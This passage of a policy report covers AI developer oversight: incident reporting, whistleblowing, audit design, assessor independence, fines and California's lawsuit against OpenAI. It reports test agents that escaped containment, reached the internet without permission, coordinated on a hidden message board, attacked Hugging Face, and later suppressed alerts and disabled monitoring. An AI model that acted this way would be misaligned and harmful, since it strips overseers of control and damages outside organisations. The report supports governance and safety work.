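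Australia's existing "limited use" protections for cybersecurity reports offer a narrower model. They restrict how the government can use what a company discloses but let it act on evidence from other sources. A parliamentary committee recommended expanding them for frontier AI companies, and the Rapid Review called for exploring something similar. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement of the new AI rules did not mention limited use protections. Limited use seems a better starting point than complete immunity, which would let a developer whose careless test broke into a hospital's network escape any penalty by reporting it promptly.

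A report that describes an unrepaired flaw could also help attackers. Security researchers therefore usually tell the software's maker first and publish after a fix, as OpenAI did when it told JFrog about Artifactory in July. A government office that collects such reports becomes a target itself, so Kolt and colleagues put information security first among the qualities a recipient needs. But confidentiality can continue after the danger has passed. A Services Australia official wrote on 18 September, three days after the agency had taken the portal offline, that he would ask OpenAI to agree to publish nothing about the breach without mutual consent. A fixed publication date, such as 90 days after the report, would keep the details of an unrepaired flaw confidential for a while without letting the company and its victim hide the incident indefinitely.

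### Employees who report

Reporting laws depend on companies to report their own failures, so employees are an important check. SB 53 gives special protection to California staff who are responsible for assessing or managing critical risks. Their employer may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53, to the state's attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. They need only reasonable cause to believe that the danger or violation exists. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and give whoever uses it monthly updates on the investigation.

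These protections would have done little to help the OpenAI team that saw an agent with forbidden internet access in May, because an agent asking others for a missing file hardly looks like a catastrophic danger. A separate California law protects any employee who reports what they reasonably believe is a violation of law, but a high threshold for reportable incidents means there are fewer violations to report. An employee of a large developer might do better by showing that the company had broken a specific promise in its safety framework.

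SB 53 might have protected the two employees who reportedly warned OpenAI's executives about poor monitoring, if they worked on risk. Talking to a newspaper is riskier, because the law does not list journalists among the recipients of protected disclosures.

Signatories to the EU Code promise not to retaliate against anyone who learns about systemic risks through work for the company and informs the authorities. That wording seems broad enough to include contractors. Since August 2026, people whose contracts fall under EU law have also had enforceable protection under the EU's whistleblowing directive. The European AI Office accepts reports through an online tool, so a contractor who found an open connection on a test machine could at least send the evidence there.

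## Audits and inspectors

A contractor can report an open connection only after noticing it, and in 2026 the people closest to the open connections and public files mostly had not noticed them. Audits are a way to look for such faults before someone finds them by accident. An audit is a check of a company's claims and practice against stated criteria, by someone independent of the work being checked. People who write about AI use the word for at least four activities, which find quite different things.

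### Four activities called auditing

Testing a model means giving it tasks and studying what it does. Checking documents means reading policies and records to see whether they are complete and satisfy a rule. Checking controls means testing whether they work, for example by trying to open a supposedly private file without a password. Stationing inspectors means placing outsiders in the company for months or years, with standing access to its staff and records. The table shows which of these methods could have found three of the lapses of 2026.

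| Activity | Anthropic's open store of drafts | Internet access in Irregular's tests | OpenAI's alert of 27 June and restart of 7 July |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | No | Only by luck, if the tester noticed the model online | No, though it might have shown a model inclined to look for ways out |
| Checking documents | Unlikely | Could have shown that nobody had written down who should close the connection | Could have shown unclear rules on stopping and restarting |
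| Checking controls | Yes, by opening files as a stranger | Yes, by trying to reach the internet | Partly, through a drill with a false alert |
| Stationing inspectors | Only if they ran the check or asked for it | Only if they ran the check or asked for it | The best chance, by reading the on-call log and asking why tests had resumed |

Most outside scrutiny of AI developers has consisted of testing models, often just before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development, and that many risks depend as much on the company's procedures as on the model. Apollo, which studies whether models deceive their developers, wants to be an embedded evaluator itself, but the record supports its argument. The model that led the attack was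 an internal prototype, so a check before release would have come too late.

Inspectors on the premises might not have done better, since OpenAI's own leaders were at the company on 5 July and did not know about the agents' message board. An inspector would need a reason to ask about such a thing and the right to see the answer.

### Grading how far to trust an audit

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes a system for grading audits. Auditors would verify a developer's safety and security claims and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and good industry practice. They would cover four kinds of risk: misuse, unintended behaviour by the AI system, theft of models or data, and wider social effects such as addiction. They would examine the whole company, since a model can cause harm even if nobody outside the company ever uses it.

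The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which tell a reader how much an auditor's conclusion takes on trust.

| Level | What the auditor examines | Access and reliance on the company | Feasible now? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly one system, over a limited period | Relies heavily on information the company provides | Yes; the best of current practice, and the suggested starting point for frontier AI generally |
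| AAL-2 | The system and risks across the company | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Deeper access, with fewer assumptions taken for granted | No |
| AAL-4 | The same range, verified continuously | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | No |

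Access grows with the level and scope of the audit. It can include a model's internal workings, the training process, how the company divides its computing power, records of decisions, and interviews with staff. Auditors could see the most sensitive material on site, under strict confidentiality agreements.

An AAL-1 audit might well have missed that the machines in Irregular's tests were online. Anthropic believed they were offline and would have told an auditor so in good faith. An auditor who relied on that statement would have repeated the mistake in the audit report. Finding the fault did not require AAL-4, however, because Anthropic was not hiding it. An auditor only had to check whether the machines were offline, which takes much less work than ruling out deception.

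Staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce helped write the paper. All three organisations stand to gain from demand for auditing, and OpenAI later engaged them as assessors. The paper warns that auditing could become a box-ticking exercise and that it needs proper standards.

### Auditors on the payroll

Banks and listed companies also have internal auditors, who check the company's own controls and report to its board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) sets out four choices for an AI developer that wants an internal audit department. The EU Code of Practice gives developers that sign it a practical reason to create one, because they must make their board or an equivalent body responsible for assurance about how they manage severe risks.

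A developer can have its internal auditors examine models, the systems around them (such as access controls and incident response), or governance, meaning who makes decisions and who can overrule them. Gomez and colleagues rate model audits as the most expensive, the most disruptive to releases and the quickest to go out of date. System audits rank in the middle on all three measures, and governance audits rank lowest. The faults of 2026 lay largely in systems and governance, so the audits most relevant to operational discipline are the less burdensome ones.

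A company can employ its own auditors, hire an outside firm, or combine the two. Gomez and colleagues favour a combination under an internal chief audit executive, who can limit outside specialists to the information they need. This arrangement exposes fewer secrets than full outsourcing, though people outside the company may doubt its independence more.

Audits can happen yearly, every few months, after an unusual event, or continuously. Gomez and colleagues cite an estimate that major models come out about every 110 days, so a company audited yearly would release about three between audits. More frequent audits keep the findings relevant but take more of the audited staff's time.

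An auditor's access may stop at organisation charts and policies, or extend to internal reports and control designs, then to interviews and incident records, and finally to logs, code and live systems. An auditor would have needed the incident records and an interview with the on-call staff to understand OpenAI's decision of 27 June, and the logs to find the message board.

Internal auditors sometimes find what outsiders miss, though they may hesitate to embarrass their employer. In 2002 internal auditors at WorldCom, an American telephone company, uncovered $3.8 billion of false accounting that the outside auditor, Arthur Andersen, had not caught. The finance chief behind the fraud asked Cynthia Cooper, who led the team, to postpone the work, but she went to the board's audit committee. An AI developer's internal auditors would also need to be able to report to such a committee without going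 through the managers in charge of releases.

### What a sample can miss

Auditors seldom have time to check everything. If 1% of a developer's configurations are faulty and an auditor picks *n* of them at random, each pick has a 99% chance of being sound, so the chance of finding at least one fault is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. A sample of 60 gives the auditor a 45% chance of finding a fault, and a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance.

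A clean sample can therefore miss many faults. If 5% of the configurations were faulty, an auditor who checked 60 would still find nothing about one time in 20. A clean result on 60 is good evidence against a fault rate much above 5%, but weak evidence against lower rates. In a company with 10,000 configurations, a 5% rate would mean 500 faults, any one of which might expose something important.

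A sample will also miss most of the faults. If 100 of the 10,000 configurations are faulty, a sample of 300 finds three on average and misses the other 97. That may be enough to show that a company manages its configurations badly, but fixing them all requires a full scan, which a program can do. Auditors can improve their odds by concentrating on dangerous places, such as machines used to test models without safeguards, but they then need a correct list of those places.

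Even a yearly audit that covers every setting can miss faults that aren't present on the day of the audit. If the auditor checks everything on one randomly chosen day a year, the chance that a given fault is present that day is the fraction of the year it lasts.

| Lapse | Approximate duration | Chance that a yearly check falls during it |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos draft open to strangers | 13 days | 4% |
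| Internet access in Irregular's tests | 6 months | 50% |
| Missing filters on Anthropic's contractor conversations | 11 months | 92% |

A check every three months would have raised the chance of finding the Mythos draft only to about 14%, whereas a daily scan would have found it within a day. A yearly auditor would probably have arrived in time to find the missing filters, but would still have had to test whether the filters worked on those particular conversations.

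Brundage and colleagues propose choosing audit methods according to how fast the thing being audited changes. Auditors would examine governance and safety culture periodically, return after a major release or serious incident, and monitor fast-changing settings automatically. Each conclusion would state the conditions it depends on and expire when they no longer hold. For example, a finding that a test environment has no internet access would expire as soon as somebody changed the network.

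A program that runs continuous checks examines only what somebody told it to examine, and it may stop working without anyone noticing. An auditor can test the program by planting harmless faults. If it misses a fifth of all faults, the chance that it catches ten planted ones in a row is about 11%, so planting ten would usually expose the weakness. The auditor should also see whether anyone responds to its alerts, because at OpenAI a working alert did not stop the run.

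### What the law requires and companies have promised

Illinois will require annual audits from 1 January 2028, but California's SB 53 has no such requirement. In a Carnegie Endowment study of the Californian law, Ziosi et al. describe its approach as trusting companies to design their own practices while government bodies verify the companies' claims. They conclude that California needs to strengthen its supply of evaluators and assessors.

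Two California bills introduced in 2025 deal with the supply of AI auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models some protection in lawsuits. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and given the public a way to report auditors' misconduct. The bills complement each other because legal protection encourages developers to seek certification but also to choose the most lenient certifier, which makes oversight of certifiers necessary.

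At the federal level, there is only a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and six technology companies signed on 29 September 2026. It covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026), a column in favour of the Accord, says that each developer also agreed to embed outside evaluators. But OpenAI says it agreed to "independent assessments of our safety controls", as quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, and a company could meet that commitment with a short visit and a report.

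Sam Altman had promised more on 12 September, when he said that OpenAI would match Anthropic's pledge to give embedded evaluators access like an employee's. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that ten days later OpenAI published four areas and seven principles for outside assessors, including time to fix problems before publication. Allowing time for repairs is reasonable, but a fixed limit would be more reassuring.

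On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describe two of the agreements. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms of the other two.

| Assessor | What it will examine | Conditions |
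|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their developers' control, and whether anyone would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports; OpenAI approves in advance the employees they may freely talk to |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest training run of the kind that rewards a model for success; a further test of its monitoring, agreed only provisionally | METR sets its own priorities within that run |
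| Transluce | How well OpenAI's own tests detect deception and similar behaviour | Six weeks from early December; OpenAI approves the staff; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | Models' internal workings during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI can ask Transluce and Apollo to remove confidential information from their reports. Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it another way. Both may explain publicly how such restrictions affected their conclusions, which can at least show readers where the gaps are.

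Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that the assessors have narrow scopes and cannot read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded assessment exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they may ask to speak to other employees. Access to Slack matters for assessing operational discipline because the messages staff send one another on the night of a decision like that of 27 June are often the best evidence about it.

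More fundamentally, the assessments concentrate on models and the systems that monitor them. METR might find another message board in the records of a training run, which would be a real improvement on May 2026. But none of the four organisations appears to have the job of checking file permissions, the isolation of test machines or the rules for restarting a run. Favourable reports from all four would therefore not rule out OpenAI publishing its source code by accident.

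### Who should do the checking

Mitch and colleagues at RAND compared seven American security regimes, in industries including nuclear power, chemicals and health care, and used them to develop four models for AI. The ratings below are their judgements, not measurements, and concern security more than safety in general.

| Model | How someone checks compliance | Security achieved | Likely compliance | Burden on industry |
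|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Audits, in-person inspections, and break-in tests by government | High | High | High |
| Authorisation to sell to the federal government | Periodic audits by outside assessors; regular scans | Medium | Medium | Medium |
| Industry certification | Periodic audits by outside assessors; regular scans | Medium to low | Medium to low | Low |
| Self-regulation with government help | No formal regime | Low | Low | Low |

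Authorisation for federal use applies only to companies that want to sell to the government, and the government may lose suppliers if it asks too much. Under industry certification, engineers who know the work write the rules, so staff may take them more seriously. But members will be reluctant to adopt rules they expect not to meet.

The Accord and OpenAI's agreements mostly fit the fourth model, although they include outside assessors. Illinois is moving towards the first. Mitch and colleagues say the choice should depend on how serious the risk is and whether market incentives are strong enough to control it. The case for government enforcement is stronger after 2026, because several of the victims were not the developers' customers and so could not punish them by switching to a competitor.

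### Who chooses, pays and dismisses the auditor

PostQuantum's *AI Governance Is Repeating Cybersecurity's Mistakes*, an essay by a security consultant, argues that an evaluator whom a company chooses, pays and holds to account will eventually reflect the company's interests, whatever the evaluator intends. This conclusion assumes that auditors are biased by depending on the companies they audit, and that AI assessors are dependent in the ways that cause this bias.

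Good experimental evidence supports the first premise. Factories in Gujarat, India, used to hire and pay their own pollution auditors. In a two-year experiment, Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) worked with the state regulator to assign auditors to some factories at random, pay them from a central fund and recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories polluted less. The experiment changed several conditions together, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or rechecking mattered most. Measuring smoke is also simpler than judging an AI developer's practice, but the more subjective job probably leaves more room for bias.

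The second premise has to be considered separately for choosing, paying and dismissing auditors. American financial auditing offers a comparison because Congress changed some of these arrangements and left others alone. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid Arthur Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other services. An auditor that objected to the accounts risked losing both fees. Enron collapsed the next year after revealing that its accounts had been badly misleading, and in 2002 Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act.

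Under the Act, a committee of independent directors, rather than the managers who prepared the accounts, chooses a listed company's auditor. OpenAI chose its four assessors itself, and must also approve the individual staff whom Transluce sends. It can legitimately screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, but a company could use the same power to exclude critics. Nothing suggests that OpenAI has done so, and a company seeking lenient assessors would be unlikely to choose METR and Apollo. It would be safer for the independent safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board to choose the assessors. That committee already receives Transluce's full findings and can hear its complaints about access.

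Payment matters least of the three. After Sarbanes-Oxley, companies still pay their auditors, but the committee sets the fee and the auditor may no longer sell the company most kinds of consulting. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI apart from computing costs, equipment and workspace. But it hopes to do a broader assessment in early 2027, with details still to be settled, and OpenAI decides whether to grant any extra access. An unpaid assessor still has something to lose if it depends on the company to invite it back. Goodfire's position is more awkward because its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers. Mowshowitz thinks this looks like contract work. He also reports that Goodfire turned down a possible takeover by OpenAI, which is some evidence of its independence.

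The power to dismiss an auditor may matter most, since an auditor who can lose the job for reporting bad news has a reason to soften it. Sarbanes-Oxley gives this power to the independent directors, and stock market rules require a company to disclose a change of auditor and any recent disagreement with the old one. An equivalent for AI would be a fixed term, with a public explanation if either party ends it early. Transluce's promise to report every request for access that OpenAI declines already has some of this effect.

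Sarbanes-Oxley also set up a board to inspect the auditors. A levy on listed companies pays for most of the board's budget, so audit firms do not choose or fund their own inspectors. Inspectors reported serious deficiencies in about 46% of the audits they reviewed in 2023, though they deliberately pick risky audits, so the overall rate is probably lower. In 2019 the audit firm KPMG paid a $50 million penalty, partly because its staff had used stolen lists of the audits that the board planned to inspect. Auditors are still not reliable despite independent selection, limits on the other services they can sell and outside inspection, but Arthur Andersen had worked without any of these safeguards.

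For AI, Brundage and colleagues recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between developers and audit firms. They also want researchers to explore ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. These measures seem well aimed, but the most important addition would be to give a person or body other than the company's managers the power to hire and dismiss auditors.

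Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI sets different terms for each assessor and makes the final decision on much of what they investigate. The magazine discloses that its parent organisation is suing OpenAI, so it has an interest in the matter too, but the article's factual points about staff approval and limited access match what Transluce and Apollo have published.

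### Examiners who stay

Government inspectors would avoid most of these problems, because the company could not choose or dismiss them. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), a proposal for federal rules, would put dedicated independent examiners inside AI companies. It compares them with federal oversight of large banks and nuclear plants, and with the Pentagon staff who work inside weapons factories. Its opening pages name no author, so it is hard to judge the plan's political support.

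Under this plan, federal agencies and national laboratories would have six months to publish a scale of hazard levels covering weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Each level would have required safeguards. Examiners would then verify the safeguards, and companies that hid known risks would face consequences. But a scale based on how dangerous a model is could leave out everyday matters, such as whether strangers can access a publishing tool.

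The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has stationed resident inspectors at American nuclear plants since the late 1970s, and added more after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979. Most sites have at least two. They can go anywhere in the plant and talk to anyone who works there, and the NRC reassigns them after at most seven years so that they don't become too close to the staff. Industry fees cover most of the agency's costs, but a plant cannot withhold its fee or ask for a more lenient inspector, which supports the view that who controls inspectors matters more than who pays them.

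Inspectors who are at a site every day can still miss serious problems, and they can come to accept familiar ones just as employees can. In 2002 workers at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant in Ohio discovered that leaking acid had eaten through about six inches of steel in the reactor's lid, leaving only a thin steel lining to hold in the pressure. The leak had gone on for years while resident inspectors worked at the plant, and the NRC's own review found that its staff had failed to follow up warning signs.

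Resident inspectors would still suit some of the failures at AI developers better than yearly auditors would. An inspector with access to the incident log could have asked on 28 June why agents were moving through OpenAI's network, and on 7 July whether anyone had read their messages. Asking these questions doesn't take much technical knowledge. In an outline of 30 November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also endorsed a legal requirement for independent embedded evaluators with "employee-like access", though they would not necessarily be government staff (Common Dreams, *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown*, 2026).

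The American government is poorly prepared to supply examiners. Its centre for testing AI has no permanent leader and an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). If each examiner cost $300,000 a year, an invented figure, placing four at each of six developers would take $7.2 million of that budget. The centre has also stopped publishing its research, and former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Examiners whom developers can't influence may therefore still answer to politicians who want a particular result.

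### Secrets, risks and qualified people

Outside assessors with deep access are a security risk. They may steal secrets, lose a laptop or fall for a phishing email, and they would be attractive targets for spies. Outside testing has already caused harm, because Irregular's settings gave several developers' models a way onto the internet. OpenAI noted that the models in that test and in the one by Britain's AI Security Institute were running with reduced safeguards, so an error by the tester mattered more than in ordinary use.

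The added risk depends on what the outsiders can do. Apollo's team of six would be a tiny addition to a company with more than 3,000 employees, but six people with access to unreleased models are a larger risk than six salespeople. OpenAI reduces this risk by having Transluce work on site with OpenAI's equipment. Gomez and colleagues also suggest tiered access, sealed rooms for reading sensitive material, and limits on how long an auditor has access and how much they can retrieve.

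Many checks of everyday practice require little secret information. Without seeing the model on a machine, an auditor can test whether the machine can reach the internet. An auditor can also scan for publicly accessible files from a computer outside the company. Developers have a good reason to restrict access to model weights, but that reason does not apply to the results of these checks. The on-call log is more sensitive because it may describe unrepaired flaws, so an auditor could read it on the premises without taking a copy.

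Qualified people are scarce, and they tend to move between developers, the groups that assess them and government. Since contributing to the Carnegie study, one writer has joined Anthropic, another has joined the California office that receives incident reports, and an adviser has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread knowledge, but someone who may want a job at a developer next year has a reason not to offend it now. Long waiting periods between such jobs would reduce this conflict of interest but also shrink the supply of auditors.

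Assessors can use AI to get through more records in the same time, but the analysis is somewhat less reliable. The three people who investigated the Hugging Face attack had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them, Ryan Greenblatt, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to Mother Jones.

The shortage of specialists is worst for audits of the models themselves. Gomez and colleagues note that audits of surrounding systems can draw on ordinary computing and security skills, and governance audits can use established methods. Large accountancy and security firms already employ many people who can inspect access settings, run an incident drill and interview an on-call engineer. Most would need some training in AI agents, but a developer could start these audits well before there are enough specialists to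 examine its models.

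## Penalties, lawsuits and the power to stop work

An auditor who finds that a test machine is connected to the internet can tell the developer to disconnect it, but usually cannot force it to. A government can fine or sue a developer that does not comply, or order it to stop work until it fixes the fault.

### When a fine is worth avoiding

The economist Gary Becker set out the basic theory of deterrence in *Crime and Punishment* (1968). Under this theory, a company that cares only about money will take a precaution when the fine for skipping it, multiplied by the chance of having to pay, exceeds the cost of the precaution.

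The chance of paying is often small because the law must cover the lapse, somebody must find out about it, and officials must prove it. If those have chances of 50%, 50% and 40% (invented figures), *p* is 10%, and a fine of $1 million costs a careless company $100,000 on average. To avoid that, the company would spend $20,000 a year on scanning for public files, but not $500,000 a year on keeping a duty officer available at night. This assumes that the precaution removes all risk of a fine, and one that only halves the risk is worth half as much.

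The maximum fines differ enormously. The last two columns of the table are for a developer with yearly revenue of $20 billion.

| Law | Maximum fine | Share of revenue | Average cost if *p* is 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | $1 million per violation | 0.005% | $100,000 |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | 0.005% or 0.015% | $100,000 or $300,000 |
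| EU AI Act | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue, or €15 million if that is more | 3%, or $600 million | $60 million |

Even the state fines are large enough to justify cheap precautions. A script that checks whether a test machine is offline costs almost nothing, so a small chance of paying $1 million should be enough reason to run it. But if stopping work for two weeks costs a developer $50 million, avoiding California's fine would not justify the delay, even if the company were otherwise certain to pay it. Avoiding the EU's maximum fine would justify the delay if the chance of paying it were above about 8%.

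"Per violation" leaves some room for argument, because a developer that skips a promised check on 100 test runs may have committed one violation or 100. California's maximum penalty would then be $1 million or $100 million. The EU figure is also a maximum, and the Commission must consider how serious a breach was and how long it lasted.

The size of a fine does not matter if the law does not cover the lapse. California can fine a developer for breaking its own safety framework, but the leak of Claude Code's source may not have broken any promise in Anthropic's framework. Outsiders can also check some promises much more easily than others. Fortune (2026) reported that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, claimed in February 2026 that OpenAI had broken its safety commitments when it launched a new coding model. The group could compare a public launch with a public document, but nobody outside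 OpenAI could have made a similar check of a package store on its research network.

### Where the arithmetic misleads

Becker's condition assumes that a lapse is a decision. An employee who forgets to exclude a file from a release has not weighed the fine, and a larger one will not make him less likely to forget. It can only lead his managers to add a second check, and they will do that only if they suspect the first is weak. Anthropic believed that Irregular's machines were offline. A higher fine might have led it to test that belief, but only if someone had doubted it.

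A fine is also seldom the only cost of a lapse. Suppose investors value a developer at $1 trillion and its owners are about to sell shares. If news of a lapse lowered the valuation by 1%, it would cost those owners $10 billion, which is 10,000 times California's maximum fine. Publicity can matter in other industries too. In *Regulation by Shaming* (2020), a study of American workplace safety, the economist Matthew Johnson estimated that one press release about a workplace's violations improved compliance at other workplaces by the same amount as 210 extra inspections would have.

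But investors do not always punish a company. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, for breaking an earlier privacy order. That was about 9% of its previous year's revenue. Its share price had risen when news of the likely settlement came out, presumably because investors had feared something worse.

A small fine can even do harm if people treat it as a price. *A Fine Is a Price* (Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini, 2000) reported that when Israeli day-care centres began to fine parents for collecting their children late, late collections roughly doubled, and they stayed high after the centres dropped the fine. Parents apparently felt they were paying for the extra time. Executives might likewise see a $1 million fine as a fee for releasing a model on schedule.

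### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court. California was the first state to sue over the cyberattacks by OpenAI's models, according to Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour*. The state has a lot to lose from a conflict with the industry. Its companies attracted $366 billion in industry-related venture capital in 2026, half of it linked to Anthropic and OpenAI, and the money helped turn a state budget deficit into a surplus (Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026)).

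The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI knowingly developed advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict control and with constant oversight. In the weeks before the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI allegedly "ignored or missed signs" that agents had escaped. The state blames a culture that put growth ahead of safety, and says OpenAI kept testing despite evidence that its safeguards could not contain its models. The state makes these allegations "on information and belief", meaning it believes them but does not claim direct knowledge, and no court has tested them.

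According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to losing control of its agents "over 80 times during testing". The state's press release says "at least 80". NPR's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reported the state's claim that this was more than OpenAI had disclosed publicly or outside researchers had found. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) points out that these are cases the company reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. The number would be more informative if the state explained what it counts as losing control, since the term could cover both an agent that loads a forbidden web page and a swarm that breaks into another company.

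Bonta relies on two legal theories, unfair competition and public nuisance. California's Unfair Competition Law bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and it protects the public as well as competitors. Public nuisance covers harm to the health, comfort or property of a whole community. A typical example is a factory that pollutes a town's air.

California wants a court order that would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026). It also wants OpenAI to remove the alleged nuisance, give up profits from the alleged misconduct, and pay civil penalties of $2,500 per violation for each defendant. The total penalty depends on what the court counts as a violation. If each loss of control were one violation, eighty of them would cost the two defendants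 $400,000 together. Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026) says the complaint attributes roughly 17,600 actions to the agents that attacked Hugging Face. If each action were a violation, the total would be about $88 million.

Courts can also base penalties on the number of misleading statements. In 2022, a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson in a case about pelvic implants, calculated mostly by counting each misleading document as a separate violation. OpenAI publishes far fewer safety documents than a medical company prints brochures, but many more people may have read them.

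OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the state seemed to be picking on OpenAI for a problem that all the big AI developers have found. He told the Associated Press that the company had published detailed reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying misaligned behaviour (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Bonta described the suit again in his newsletter on 22 November, but Reuters' *California AG Bonta filed lawsuit against OpenAI over model security, public safety* mentioned no new filing or ruling.

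### What the state has to prove

The state's claim that OpenAI misled people looks stronger than its nuisance claim. To win, the state must identify particular statements and show that they were likely to deceive the public. It does not have to show that OpenAI could have foreseen the break-in, so the fact that the software flaws were unknown is a weak defence. OpenAI has acknowledged that it did not use its most promising monitoring on the evaluations that led to the break-in. If it had promised constant oversight of those evaluations, that promise would have been false even if no break-in had occurred.

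The dispute will probably be about what OpenAI promised. According to Headwaters Wire, the complaint alleges that OpenAI failed to build the continuous, robust monitoring its own safety framework called for. OpenAI could reply that the framework described a goal, or that it applied to models in use and not to research prototypes. Courts also tend to excuse vague boasts, so a specific claim like "we monitor every run" carries more legal risk than "we take safety seriously".

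To win the nuisance claim, the state must show that OpenAI's conduct caused a substantial and unreasonable interference with something the public shares, and that this affected a considerable number of people. According to Reuters, the state's theory is that OpenAI impeded Californians' use of their property by disrupting local organisations and services. The break-in at Hugging Face seems a fairly narrow injury to support that theory, so the complaint relies on the risk to every internet-connected service. OpenAI can argue that a risk does not yet count as an interference.

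American courts disagree about how broadly public nuisance law applies. In 2017 a California appeals court upheld a nuisance judgment against paint companies that had promoted lead paint for homes while knowing it was dangerous, though it limited the judgment to older houses. In 2021 Oklahoma's highest court threw out a $465 million nuisance judgment against Johnson & Johnson over opioid painkillers, because it thought the state was using nuisance law to regulate a product. It helps Bonta that he is suing in California and that his complaint is about OpenAI's own tests rather than what its customers did with a product.

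Foreseeability matters most here. In its complaint, the state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", while OpenAI says it was unprecedented and depended on flaws nobody knew about. Courts usually ask whether a company could foresee the general kind of harm, not the exact way it came about. This test favours the state, particularly for the period after 5 July, when OpenAI's staff found that agents had taken over the package store. OpenAI's best evidence is that its responders repaired the store and checked that outside access failed before the tests resumed.

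The state also has to choose whether to say that OpenAI "ignored" the warnings or "missed" them. If staff understood the warnings and continued anyway, that supports the allegation that OpenAI acted knowingly. If different teams each saw part of the problem, as OpenAI's own account suggests, the company was careless, but it is harder to say who knew. A lawsuit can help settle this because Bonta's lawyers can demand internal messages and question witnesses under oath, including whoever approved the restart on 7 July.

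OpenAI has contested foreseeability in other cases. It is asking a Florida court to dismiss a suit over a mass shooting, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). It has also asked a California judge to dismiss 41 suits over a school shooting in Canada. The plaintiffs say two employees who reviewed the killer's ChatGPT account recommended contacting the police. OpenAI says the account did not meet its threshold for doing so, and that ChatGPT is an online service, not a product (Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026)). These arguments would help it less against Bonta, because a person carried out each shooting, whereas OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face during a test OpenAI was running.

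Showing that other developers have the same problem is not a complete defence either. In 1928 two coal barges sank in a storm off New Jersey after the tugs towing them, which had no working radios, missed the weather warnings. Few tug owners supplied radios at the time, but in 1932 an appeals court held the tugs' owner liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt an obvious precaution. METR has told Congress that many frontier developers mainly use other AI systems to watch the models they test, or rely on instructions to the models (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). OpenAI could cite this to show that its practice was normal, though Bonta could use it to argue that the industry's standard was too low.

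Even if Bonta wins on the facts, some remedies may be hard to apply. OpenAI did not sell the research prototype that led the attack, so a court would struggle to identify the profits from testing it unsafely. OpenAI will also argue that it has already fixed the problem. The state responds that the danger continues. According to the Associated Press, it notes that OpenAI reported in early October that agents used inside the company had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

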